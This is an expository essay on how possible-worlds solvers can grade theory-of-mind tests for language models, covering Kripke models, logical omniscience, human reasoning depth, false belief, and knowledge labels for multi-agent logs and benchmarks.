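### A fixed answer without a fixed Kripke model

A grader needs only a description that settles the test question, even if it is incomplete. Artemov gives an example in which the father announces that exactly $k$ children are muddy. The story doesn't specify whether the children already knew their own status, so it has no exact Kripke model. But a child who sees $k$ muddy faces must be clean, and a child who sees $k - 1$ must be muddy, so in every Kripke model that fits the story, every child knows their own status after the announcement.

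Artemov's remedy is to write the story as a set of statements and accept only what holds in every Kripke model that satisfies them. A hypothesis can then be true in all of these models, false in all of them, or not settled. *MindGames* uses a weaker test. Its solver checks a hypothesis in every world that the premise leaves open, but all those worlds belong to one Kripke model, and choosing that model assumes that the agents know what the others can observe.

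The remedy requires extra computation. To find out whether a statement follows, a program has to check whether any Kripke model satisfies both the description and the statement's negation. Verbrugge (2023) points out in *Reasoning about Reasoning about Reasoning* that this kind of problem is PSPACE-hard for several agents in S5 or KD45, and EXPTIME-hard, which is thought to be harder still, if the statements can mention common knowledge. This difficulty hardly matters for a story with three people and two announcements.

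Artemov also suggests that people who work with a single Kripke model often get the right answer because they try not to use features of it that the description doesn't support, much as a geometry student doesn't rely on the accidental proportions of a drawing. A solver doesn't exclude such features, so it returns "yes" when asked whether Alice knows that Bob doesn't know how the coin landed.

### Agents who draw every conclusion

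Even when the story does fix a Kripke model, its agents are unlike people, because they know every consequence of what they know. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and it follows directly from the truth clause for knowledge. Suppose that in world $w$ agent $i$ knows $p$ and also knows that $p$ implies $q$. Then $p$ and $p \to q$ are both true in every world the agent considers possible. So $q$ is true in all of those worlds too, and by the truth clause the agent knows $q$:

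$$K_i p \land K_i(p \to q) \;\to\; K_i q.$$

Repeating this step means that the agent knows the conclusion of any chain of reasoning, however long. The argument doesn't depend on which worlds the agent considers possible, so switching from S5 to KD45 doesn't avoid this result. Agents in KD45 believe every consequence of their beliefs.

In *Knowing the Model*, Artemov (2016) imagines someone who knows the standard axioms of arithmetic but not a certain theorem, because nobody has found a proof yet. To represent this ignorance, a Kripke model must include a world that the person considers possible, where the axioms are true and the theorem is false. No such world exists, because the theorem follows from the axioms.

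The usual reply is that the solver computes *implicit* knowledge, meaning what follows from an agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. This is why *MindGames* asks what people "can know". On this view, omniscience is a standard of correctness and not a claim about psychology, just as a teacher marks a long division wrong even if most people would have made the same mistake.

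The reply works well for one agent reasoning alone, but less well when other agents' answers serve as evidence, because those answers depend on what the agents actually worked out. Agent 1 rules out 101 because agent 0 would have known the answer in that world. If agent 0 is a little slow, she might have seen agent 1's clean face and still failed to draw the conclusion. Agent 1 should then reply "I don't know" in round 2, however well she reasons.

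The *MindGames* problem about Karl and Hyacinth has the same weakness. The solver removes the world where only Karl is muddy, because he could work out there that not everyone is. If "does not know" in the announcement means only that he hasn't worked it out, that world stays, and the label changes from "entailment" to "not entailment". The solver's reading is the natural one here because the inference is so short. It would be less natural if the inference took three or four steps.

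Standard dynamic epistemic logic needs to assume that all agents are perfect reasoners and that this is common knowledge, as Minculescu (2024) explains in *Cutting Cheryl's Birthday cake*. Some versions of the puzzle state that the agents are perfect reasoners. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024), for example, includes the sentence "The children are, of course, perfect logicians." The prompts used by Gabay and colleagues contain no such sentence.

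### Logics for limited reasoners

Other logics drop the idealisation, including one that deals with things an agent has never thought about. In Artemov's example, Ann is about to bet on a coin toss without realising that the stakes are so high that she needs insurance. A Kripke model can represent her ignorance only by adding worlds she considers possible in which the stakes are lower. But then she is wondering about the stakes and ought to look into insurance. Artemov builds this larger Kripke model, records what is true in the worlds with high stakes, and deletes the others. The stakes are then high in every remaining world, but Ann still doesn't know that they are.

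This doesn't help much with the muddy children puzzle. Artemov keeps the axioms of S5, including the formula displayed above, so his agents still make every inference the puzzle requires. Ann even knows that she doesn't know about the stakes, which is strange for someone who has never considered them.

A second approach limits how deeply agents can reason about each other. In Arthaud and Rinard's *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (2023), each agent has a depth, and an announcement does not inform agents whose depth is too small for its nested layers of knowledge. For those agents, the updated Kripke model keeps a copy of the situation before the announcement. Verbrugge describes a related logic, TOMPAL, that counts only switches between people's perspectives and does not limit reasoning about one's own knowledge.

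She illustrates it with the game of Aces and Eights. Three players each hold two cards from a deck of four aces and four eights, and see only the other players' cards. A player who sees all four eights knows she has two aces. If a player says she doesn't know her cards, everyone should rule out the deal in which the other two hold all four eights, but an agent who cannot take her perspective keeps it as a possibility.

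A solver for such a logic could give a separate label for each depth. In the three-agent example, agent 1 needs to take agent 0's perspective once, so her round 2 label is "I don't know" at depth zero and "Yes" at depth one. These labels would be a good way to describe a language model's mistakes. They wouldn't replace the ordinary label, because the story doesn't specify how deeply agent 1 can think.

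### How well people solve these puzzles

Experiments with people show how far ordinary reasoners are from the perfect reasoner. Minculescu gave people versions of Cheryl's Birthday, a puzzle in which Cheryl tells one friend the month of her birthday and another the day, and the two work out the date from each other's remarks. She wrote each version to require a given order of reasoning about other minds, and used several scenarios.

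| Order of reasoning required | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 82.1% | 131 seconds |
| Second | 51.2% | 194 seconds |
| Third | 34.5% | 258 seconds |
| Fourth | 2.4% | 262 seconds |

The scenario made no difference to accuracy or time, so the decline probably comes from the reasoning rather than the wording. The wrong answers fitted a model in which people simplify a remark that is too complicated by dropping layers of knowledge until two are left. For instance, "Albert knows that Bernard knows that Albert doesn't know" becomes "Bernard knows that Albert doesn't know". Dropping layers from the front fitted the answers better than dropping them from the back.

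Verbrugge and her colleagues reanalysed data on Aces and Eights from a 2021 study by Cedegao, Ham and Holliday. They estimated that second-order reasoning was the most common, but Minculescu is sceptical of this data set. A player can pass some of the harder rounds by always saying that she doesn't know her cards, so an honest beginner may look like an expert. Tests of language models have the same problem when one reply is correct too often.

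These results don't undermine the solver's labels as a standard of correct reasoning, but they do rule out using them as a standard of human-like reasoning. A language model that imitated people perfectly would get about one fourth-order puzzle in forty right. The annotators who averaged 94% on *MindGames* were researchers working on shallower problems, so their score is weak evidence of how people in general would do on deeper ones.

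### People who are wrong about what they know

S5 also misdescribes anyone with a false belief. It includes the disputed rule of negative introspection, under which agents who don't know something know that they don't. Sally breaks this rule in the simplest false-belief story. She doesn't know that the marble is in the basket, because it isn't there. By negative introspection, she should know that she doesn't know this, but she thinks she does.

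A small change in wording can make a test's answer wrong. The answer to "Does Sally know where the marble is?" is "no", but the answer to "Does Sally think she knows where the marble is?" is "yes". A generator that translates both "knows" and "thinks" with the knowledge operator can never label "Sally thinks that $p$" as true when $p$ is false.

The elimination algorithm of Gabay and colleagues can produce a more obvious error if adapted to false announcements. Suppose the father tells the three agents that at least two of them are muddy, but only agent 2 is. Agent 0 sees that agent 1 is clean, concludes that she herself must be muddy, and would answer "Yes". The algorithm also rules out every status for her except muddy. But it then takes the label from her actual status, a step that is safe when knowledge is always true, and returns "No" because she is clean.

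None of this affects puzzles in which every announcement is true and agents learn only from what they see and hear, since S5 fits those by design. For other stories, the tester should use a logic of belief to label questions about what people think. Questions about what they know need more care, because a true belief may not count as knowledge. If someone feels certain for no good reason that her face is clean, and happens to be right, she has a true belief, but few people would say that she knows it.

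### Does a right answer show an understanding of minds?

The solver gets every question right, yet hardly anyone would say it understands other people. This raises the question of whether the test measures the ability it is named after, which psychologists call construct validity.

A score is evidence of an ability only when combined with what we know about how the answers were produced. The solver only compares rows of zeros and ones. It cannot read the story or decide which facts matter. A language model has to do both, so its correct answers show more than the solver's do. But they still show only that the model can keep track of who has which information, and a claim limited to that ability would be well supported.

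Verbrugge holds that having a theory of mind takes more than solving some known false-belief tasks. She reports 2023 experiments in which a Leiden group compared language models with children aged seven and eight. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better than the children on stories about jokes, sarcasm and white lies, but worse on second-order false-belief stories that differed a good deal from the original. Both models are obsolete, but the contrast is still a reason not to judge the whole ability by one kind of test.

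The solver also can't answer many questions about minds. For example, it can't determine whether Ann wants Bob to open the window when she remarks that the room is warm. We could add "Ann wants the window open" to a Kripke model as a basic statement, but no rule of epistemic logic would derive it from her remark. Such questions need labels from another source.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) covers this wider ground with 895 short stories that include hints, social blunders and attempts at persuasion. In one story, Xiao Hong wants her colleague Xiao Li's bigger office. A language model has to list the relevant facts and what each character believes, for instance that Xiao Hong must persuade Xiao Li to leave. It also has to label given beliefs in seven ways, such as whether a belief is true, who shares it, how the character came to hold it and whether it concerns an emotion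 or an intention.

These labels rest on human judgement, but mostly indirectly. People annotated only 21 stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that agreed with them most closely, produced the 22,343 labelled beliefs for the other 895, and nobody audited the finished set. On the 21 stories, three annotators agreed on 92.4% of the labels. That figure may be too high, because the annotators were checking labels that another language model had already filled in.

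Agreement was lowest on who has access to a belief (85.9%) and whether it is true (86.7%). A Kripke model would define these two labels more clearly than the others, so a solver could assign them in stories simple enough to formalise. This would remove disagreement about the definitions, but not about what happened in the story.

The scores for listing beliefs also depend on which model writes the reference list and which model compares the answers with it. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced Claude's lists with those of Mistral Large, all seven models that they rescored gained between 1.6 and 7.1 points, and Gemma 3 27B overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro for first place. When they kept Claude's lists but used Llama 3.3 70B instead of GPT-5 to judge the matches, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. A solver's label never shifts in this way, but solvers can handle only a much narrower range of questions.

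### Safeguards for a solver-graded test

The easiest safeguard is to state in the story what is common knowledge. For the gymnasts, the coach could read out, in front of everyone, whose results are on each sheet. The prompt could add that all the gymnasts reason perfectly and that they all know this about each other. These two sentences would remove most of the ambiguity in the partial-view puzzles.

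The tester can then compute each label under every reading that the text still allows. With three agents, a program can simply list the 256 worlds described above. With ten there are far too many observation matrices to list, but a compact encoding can describe them. Let $p_j$ mean that agent $j$ is muddy and $s_{ij}$ that agent $i$ sees agent $j$. In the notation used earlier for Sally, where letters with a prime describe a world that the agent considers possible, the formula for agent $i$ is

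$$\bigwedge_j (s_{ij} \leftrightarrow s'_{ij}) \;\land\; \bigwedge_j \big(s_{ij} \to (p_j \leftrightarrow p'_j)\big).$$

The agent knows whom she sees and what their status is. Showing that a label depends on knowing the matrix often doesn't require a full computation. It is enough to find one alternative matrix that fits everything the agent has seen and heard but gives her the opposite status, like the one for child 0 above.

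The tester should first try to repair the story. If a label still varies between readings, the tester should drop the question and report how many were dropped. Repair is better because most of the dropped questions would come from the later rounds, which test reasoning about other people. Doubt about the others' views doesn't affect round 1 questions, since what an agent knows in round 1 depends only on the announcement and on what she sees.

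Finally, people should check a random sample of the questions. They can read each story next to a plain-English list of the solver's assumptions, such as "Ann can see Bob, and everyone knows this", and mark any that a reasonable reader might reject. They shouldn't be asked to solve the puzzles, because people do poorly on third- and fourth-order ones. If they find no fault in a sample of 100 questions, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the whole set are faulty.

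## Could a solver grade agents that exchange messages and use tools?

The puzzles so far fit into one prompt, and everyone in them hears everything said. Developers also run language models as agents, which work on a task over many steps, call tools such as a file editor, and send each other messages. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that such agents have different prompts, tools and reasoning, which they don't automatically share. Mistakes about who knows what then have practical consequences. For example, an agent might delete a file because it wrongly assumes that another agent has copied it.

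### Knowledge and local states

Computer scientists worked out in the 1980s what it means for one machine in a network to know something. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses set out the approach in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. With Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, they developed it into the framework that *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* calls interpreted systems.

A *run* is one complete way that events could unfold, and a *point* $(r, t)$ is the moment $t$ in the run $r$. At each point every agent has a *local state*, which contains all the information the agent has access to. Write $s_i(r,t)$ for the local state of agent $i$. The agent knows $p$ at a point if $p$ is true at every possible point where its local state is the same:

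$$(r,t) \models K_i p \quad \text{if and only if} \quad (r',t') \models p \text{ for every } (r',t') \text{ with } s_i(r',t') = s_i(r,t).$$

This is the usual truth clause for knowledge, with points as the possible worlds. Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so the logic is S5, and a solver can work as before once someone has specified the points.

A log doesn't specify which runs were possible, because it records only one. As *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* explains, you generally can't tell whether an agent knows something from its local state alone. You also need the other possible runs. Suppose a tool prints "backup complete". If it prints this only after making a backup, an agent that reads the message knows that there is a backup. If it sometimes prints the same words after a failed attempt, the agent doesn't know, even when the backup succeeded.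 The log of a successful backup is the same in both cases. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) describes knowledge as having "ample evidence", and the message provides that only if the tool never prints it without making a backup.

Messages between agents raise the same problem. If B writes "the door code is 4471", A knows that B wrote it. A knows the code only if the rules exclude runs in which B is mistaken or made it up. Language models make things up, so a tester might script B's messages and tell A that they are always true.

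### What is the local state of a language model?

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) gives a rule of thumb that an agent's local state should contain the information the agent may use when choosing its actions. A language model's next output depends on its trained weights and on its context, the text it receives as input at that step. The context usually includes instructions, earlier messages and the results of tool calls, so these belong in the local state.

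Stored notes are less clear-cut. If an agent has to open a file to read its notes, their content can't affect its next step until it does. A tester grading the language model should therefore count a note only once it is in the context, but a tester grading the whole product, including its memory, can reasonably count the note from the start.

Agents may also forget during long tasks, since an agent program may replace older text with a summary when the context fills up. Halpern and Moses describe two ways to treat this. Under the complete-history interpretation, the local state includes everything the agent has ever sent and received, so it never forgets. If only its current state counts, it can forget, because two different histories may lead to the same state. Suppose an agent reads that a server is down, and the summary leaves this out. The first interpretation gives the label "knows"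 and the second "does not know". Both labels are worth computing, because if an agent later says it doesn't know whether the server is up, a grader can compare them to tell whether the summary omitted the information or the agent failed to use it.

Either way, the label describes what the agent's information entails, whether or not the agent has drawn the conclusion. The agent's answers and actions are measured separately. For example, an agent whose context includes a settings file with the line "port 8080" knows the port number by this definition, but it might answer "80" when asked and then connect to 8080.

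Halpern and Moses mention a stricter reading, under which a machine knows a fact only if a designated part of its storage explicitly contains it. A text search could check this, but it would miss any unstored facts the agent could infer.

### Facts learned in training

Language models also know things that are not in their context, and the definition handles this knowledge badly. Halpern and Moses note that every agent knows whatever is true at all points of the system, even an agent whose local state never changes. If Paris is the capital of France in every run, the solver will label every agent as knowing it, which happens to be right. But if a village's population is the same in every run, the solver will also label an agent as knowing that number when the agent has never read about the village.

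The tester could instead add runs in which the capital is Lyon. Then no agent counts as knowing the capital until it has read it, although any current language model would answer correctly. To get both cases right, the tester would have to know which facts the model retained from training. An engineer can list the information put into an ordinary program beforehand, but nobody can do this for a language model, whose answers may also depend on how the question is worded.

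The practical solution is to ask only about facts the tester makes up for each run. An agent can't have learned a random four-digit door code in training, and it has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing the code. General knowledge and word meanings can then stay the same across runs, since no question depends on them.

### Two agents and an unreliable channel

Suppose agent A runs the tests for a piece of software. If they fail, A sends agent B a message to say so, and if they pass, A sends nothing. B acknowledges the message, A acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. The agents never resend a message, and they acknowledge only messages they receive. The channel may lose any message without notifying either agent, and both agents know all these rules.

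Once the channel has lost a message and the exchange has stopped, the possible situations can differ only in whether the tests failed and how many messages arrived.

| Messages delivered | A cannot rule out | B cannot rule out | Newly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | one delivered | the tests passed | A knows that the tests failed |
| One | none delivered | two delivered | B knows that they failed |
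| Two | three delivered | one delivered | A knows that B knows |
| Three | two delivered | four delivered | B knows that A knows that B knows |

As with Ann and Bob's e-mails, a sender who gets no reply can't tell whether the message arrived. In the second row, for all A knows, either its own message or B's reply went missing.

The worlds form a line: "the tests passed", "none delivered", "one delivered" and so on. B can't tell the first and second apart, A can't tell the second and third apart, and they alternate from there. After $n$ deliveries, $n + 1$ steps along the line lead back to the world where the tests passed. Each delivery adds a step to this path but never breaks it, so the tests' failure never becomes common knowledge.

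Halpern and Moses prove a general version of this. If delivery isn't guaranteed, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge had no messages arrived. (With a clock that everyone can see, it does become common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.)

Their main application is the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must attack together or not at all, and can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised it in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough for a safe attack. The sender of the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must therefore attack even if it didn't arrive, so one message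 fewer would also have been enough. Repeating the argument brings the number down to zero, but with no messages the generals have no plan to attack, so no number is enough.

Two software agents face the same problem when they must switch to a new data format at the same moment because the service would break if only one switched. No number of "confirmed" messages will make the switch safe, so a test shouldn't penalize the agents for failing to reach certainty.

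On a different platform, one message could create common knowledge. If the software always puts each message into both agents' contexts at the same step, and both agents know this, then A's first message is a public announcement. A log with one delivered message could come from either platform, and the correct labels depend on which one produced it.

### Three questions from one log

Suppose the log shows that the tests failed, A's message arrived, B's acknowledgement arrived, and the channel lost A's next message. A solver that has the rules as well as the log could label these questions:

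1. *To B, after A's message arrives: "Did the tests fail?"* The label is "Yes". If the tester asks before the message arrives, it is "I don't know".
2. *To A, before the acknowledgement arrives: "Does B know that the tests failed?"* The label is "I don't know". B does know by then, but A has no evidence that the message got through.
3. *To B, at the end: "Does A know that you know?"* The label is again "I don't know", because B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived.

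Anyone who reads the whole log can see that the true answer is "yes" all three times, but the agent has enough information to say so only in the first case. An agent that answers "Yes" to the second or third question is treating a message it sent as one the other agent received. The computation is small, since even if ten messages could each get lost independently, there would be only 1,024 patterns of loss to check.

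"B knows" here means only that the message is in B's context. Sulc (2026) points out in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* that sending an agent a message doesn't establish that the agent understood it. The first question tests whether B understood the message.

Labels like these are easy to get wrong without a solver. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) includes a computer-generated task in which A puts a red ball in a box and tells B, and then C opens the box and sees the ball. A language model marks the answers using a scoring guide that requires A to know that both B and C know what is in the box. But no event in the story lets A find out that C looked. A solver would not conclude that A knows this about C unless someone had added a rule that A sees everything C does.

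### A verifier for conversations

The nearest working system is a verifier that Qisong He and colleagues at the University of Liverpool published in May 2026 in *Grounded Continuation*. During a conversation, it checks whether a language model's next statement still has support in what has been said so far, but it doesn't grade agents.

For each claim, the symbolic part records who made it, which earlier claims it depends on, which claims count against it, and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. A language model translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising or revising. A claim is *grounded* if it and every claim it depends on, directly or indirectly, are active or resolved.

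In one scripted conversation, Alice chooses a software library for a document editor, partly because the company hasn't confirmed its plans for long-running documents. A week later, the company confirms them. The program follows the recorded links backwards from that assumption and flags Alice's decision for review, but doesn't flag unrelated decisions.

This helps most when facts change. One benchmark presents a long list of numbered facts, more than a third of which are later replaced, and asks for the current values. With ordinary retrieval, which looks up facts that resemble the question, five language models answered 46% to 95% of the simple questions correctly. With the verifier's records, they scored 94% to 98%. On questions that require linking several facts, the range rose from 4% to 13% with retrieval to 64% to 74% with the records. For 61 of these 400 questions, though, the benchmark's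 expected answer seems to rest on a fact that a later entry had replaced. On long open-ended conversations, the verifier did better than retrieval only where someone had revised a relevant fact. All five models, including GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may need less help.

For the scores on the numbered facts, the program received the updates in a structured form. When GPT-4o read the raw text instead, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points for the three models tested. But the facts are sentences like "The capital of India is New Delhi", which are easy to translate into formal terms. A scripted conversation between three engineers was much harder. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of four readers overall, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of turns. It did so in only 30% of the four turns that mattered most, such as the one where the group drops a theory. Translation errors like these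 undermine the program's guarantees, which cover only what it has recorded.

Even with perfect reading, a claim can be grounded without being known, or known without being grounded. The paper defines knowledge in the usual way, over possible worlds, but its check uses only the recorded links and the status of each claim.

A claim can be grounded without anyone knowing it. The program treats any sincere assertion as an observation that needs no further support, so a sincere mistake is grounded until someone corrects it. Near the end of the engineers' conversation, Carol suggests that a bug in the login system overloaded a shared data store. Alice finds this plausible and explains how it could have happened. The program then deletes every world in which the explanation is false, so all three engineers count as knowing it. They have good reason to believe it, but they have not seen enough to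 rule out every other cause.

An agent can also know something that isn't grounded. In the two-child muddy children puzzle, Bob can work out that he is clean as soon as Alice says she knows that she is muddy. Until someone records that conclusion, the verifier has nothing to trace and returns "ungrounded". The definition also requires *every* supporting claim to stand. If two engineers independently confirm a fault and one withdraws, the claim loses its grounding, although the other engineer's evidence may be enough on its own.

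In both scripted conversations, everyone hears every utterance. The verifier therefore hasn't been tested on a case like the message-loss example, which is difficult because agents have received different messages.

### What tests of agents grade instead

A search of preprints from 2026 found no test that uses a possible-worlds solver to compute what language-model agents know from their logs. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) describes agents that each maintain a Kripke model and update it from messages, but these agents are simulated network devices, not language models. Other systems check logs with temporal logic, such as *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks the order of an agent's tool calls. It could show that an agent opened a file before editing it, but not what the agent learned from the file.

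The closest test is *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Language models control agents in a simulated house, where each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms, and may be limited to a few messages. The goal might require that a bowl is on the table and that a second agent knows it is there. The state of the house determines whether the agents succeed. Separately, at the end, each agent answers a question about what another agent knows.

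These are the average scores per attempt for four of the seven models tested:

| Language model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: questions | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

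Juneja and colleagues conclude that language models can often report what their partners know but can't reliably act on it. The results on the hard tasks fit that conclusion, since no model completed any of them in all three attempts. But on the standard tasks, both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The generator for the hard tasks received more examples of tasks that models had failed to complete, which would lower the completion scores but wouldn't explain why the questions were easier. The questions in the two sets may therefore not be comparable.

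*EnactToM* also has a simpler definition of knowledge, in which an agent knows a fact if it has observed the fact or been told it. A program could apply that rule to a log without modelling possible worlds, but it would miss what agents know by inference. If an agent hears that the key is in one of three drawers and finds two of them empty, it knows the key is in the third, even though it hasn't seen the key or been told which drawer it is in.

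A solver could supply better labels only in a simulation like this one, where the tester controls the facts and the channels. *EpiAgent* (2026), a method for training agents to infer each other's private information, does not use such labels because they are often unavailable in real settings.

Within a simulation, a solver could also help explain failures. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) compared language models on eighteen tasks. No two models' scores clearly differed when the agents had central access to the information, but five of the six pairs did when the agents had to get it from others. In the records, the larger gaps are linked to information that agents never obtained, but this doesn't establish that the missing information caused them.

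*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing what such a solver would need. A hidden formal description determines whether each action is possible, and an impossible action ends the attempt. The agents have separate commands for looking and for acting. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the language model wrote a full plan in advance, but at most 40% when it acted step by step. The agents mostly acted without first checking the current state.

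Nothing in this environment happens by chance, so an agent that has read the starting situation and the effects of each action has enough information to work out the current state without looking. For each impossible action an agent tried, a solver could list every state that fits what the agent had read so far. If the action was impossible in all of them, the agent had enough information to rule it out and didn't use it. If the action was possible in some of them, the agent was guessing and should have looked first.
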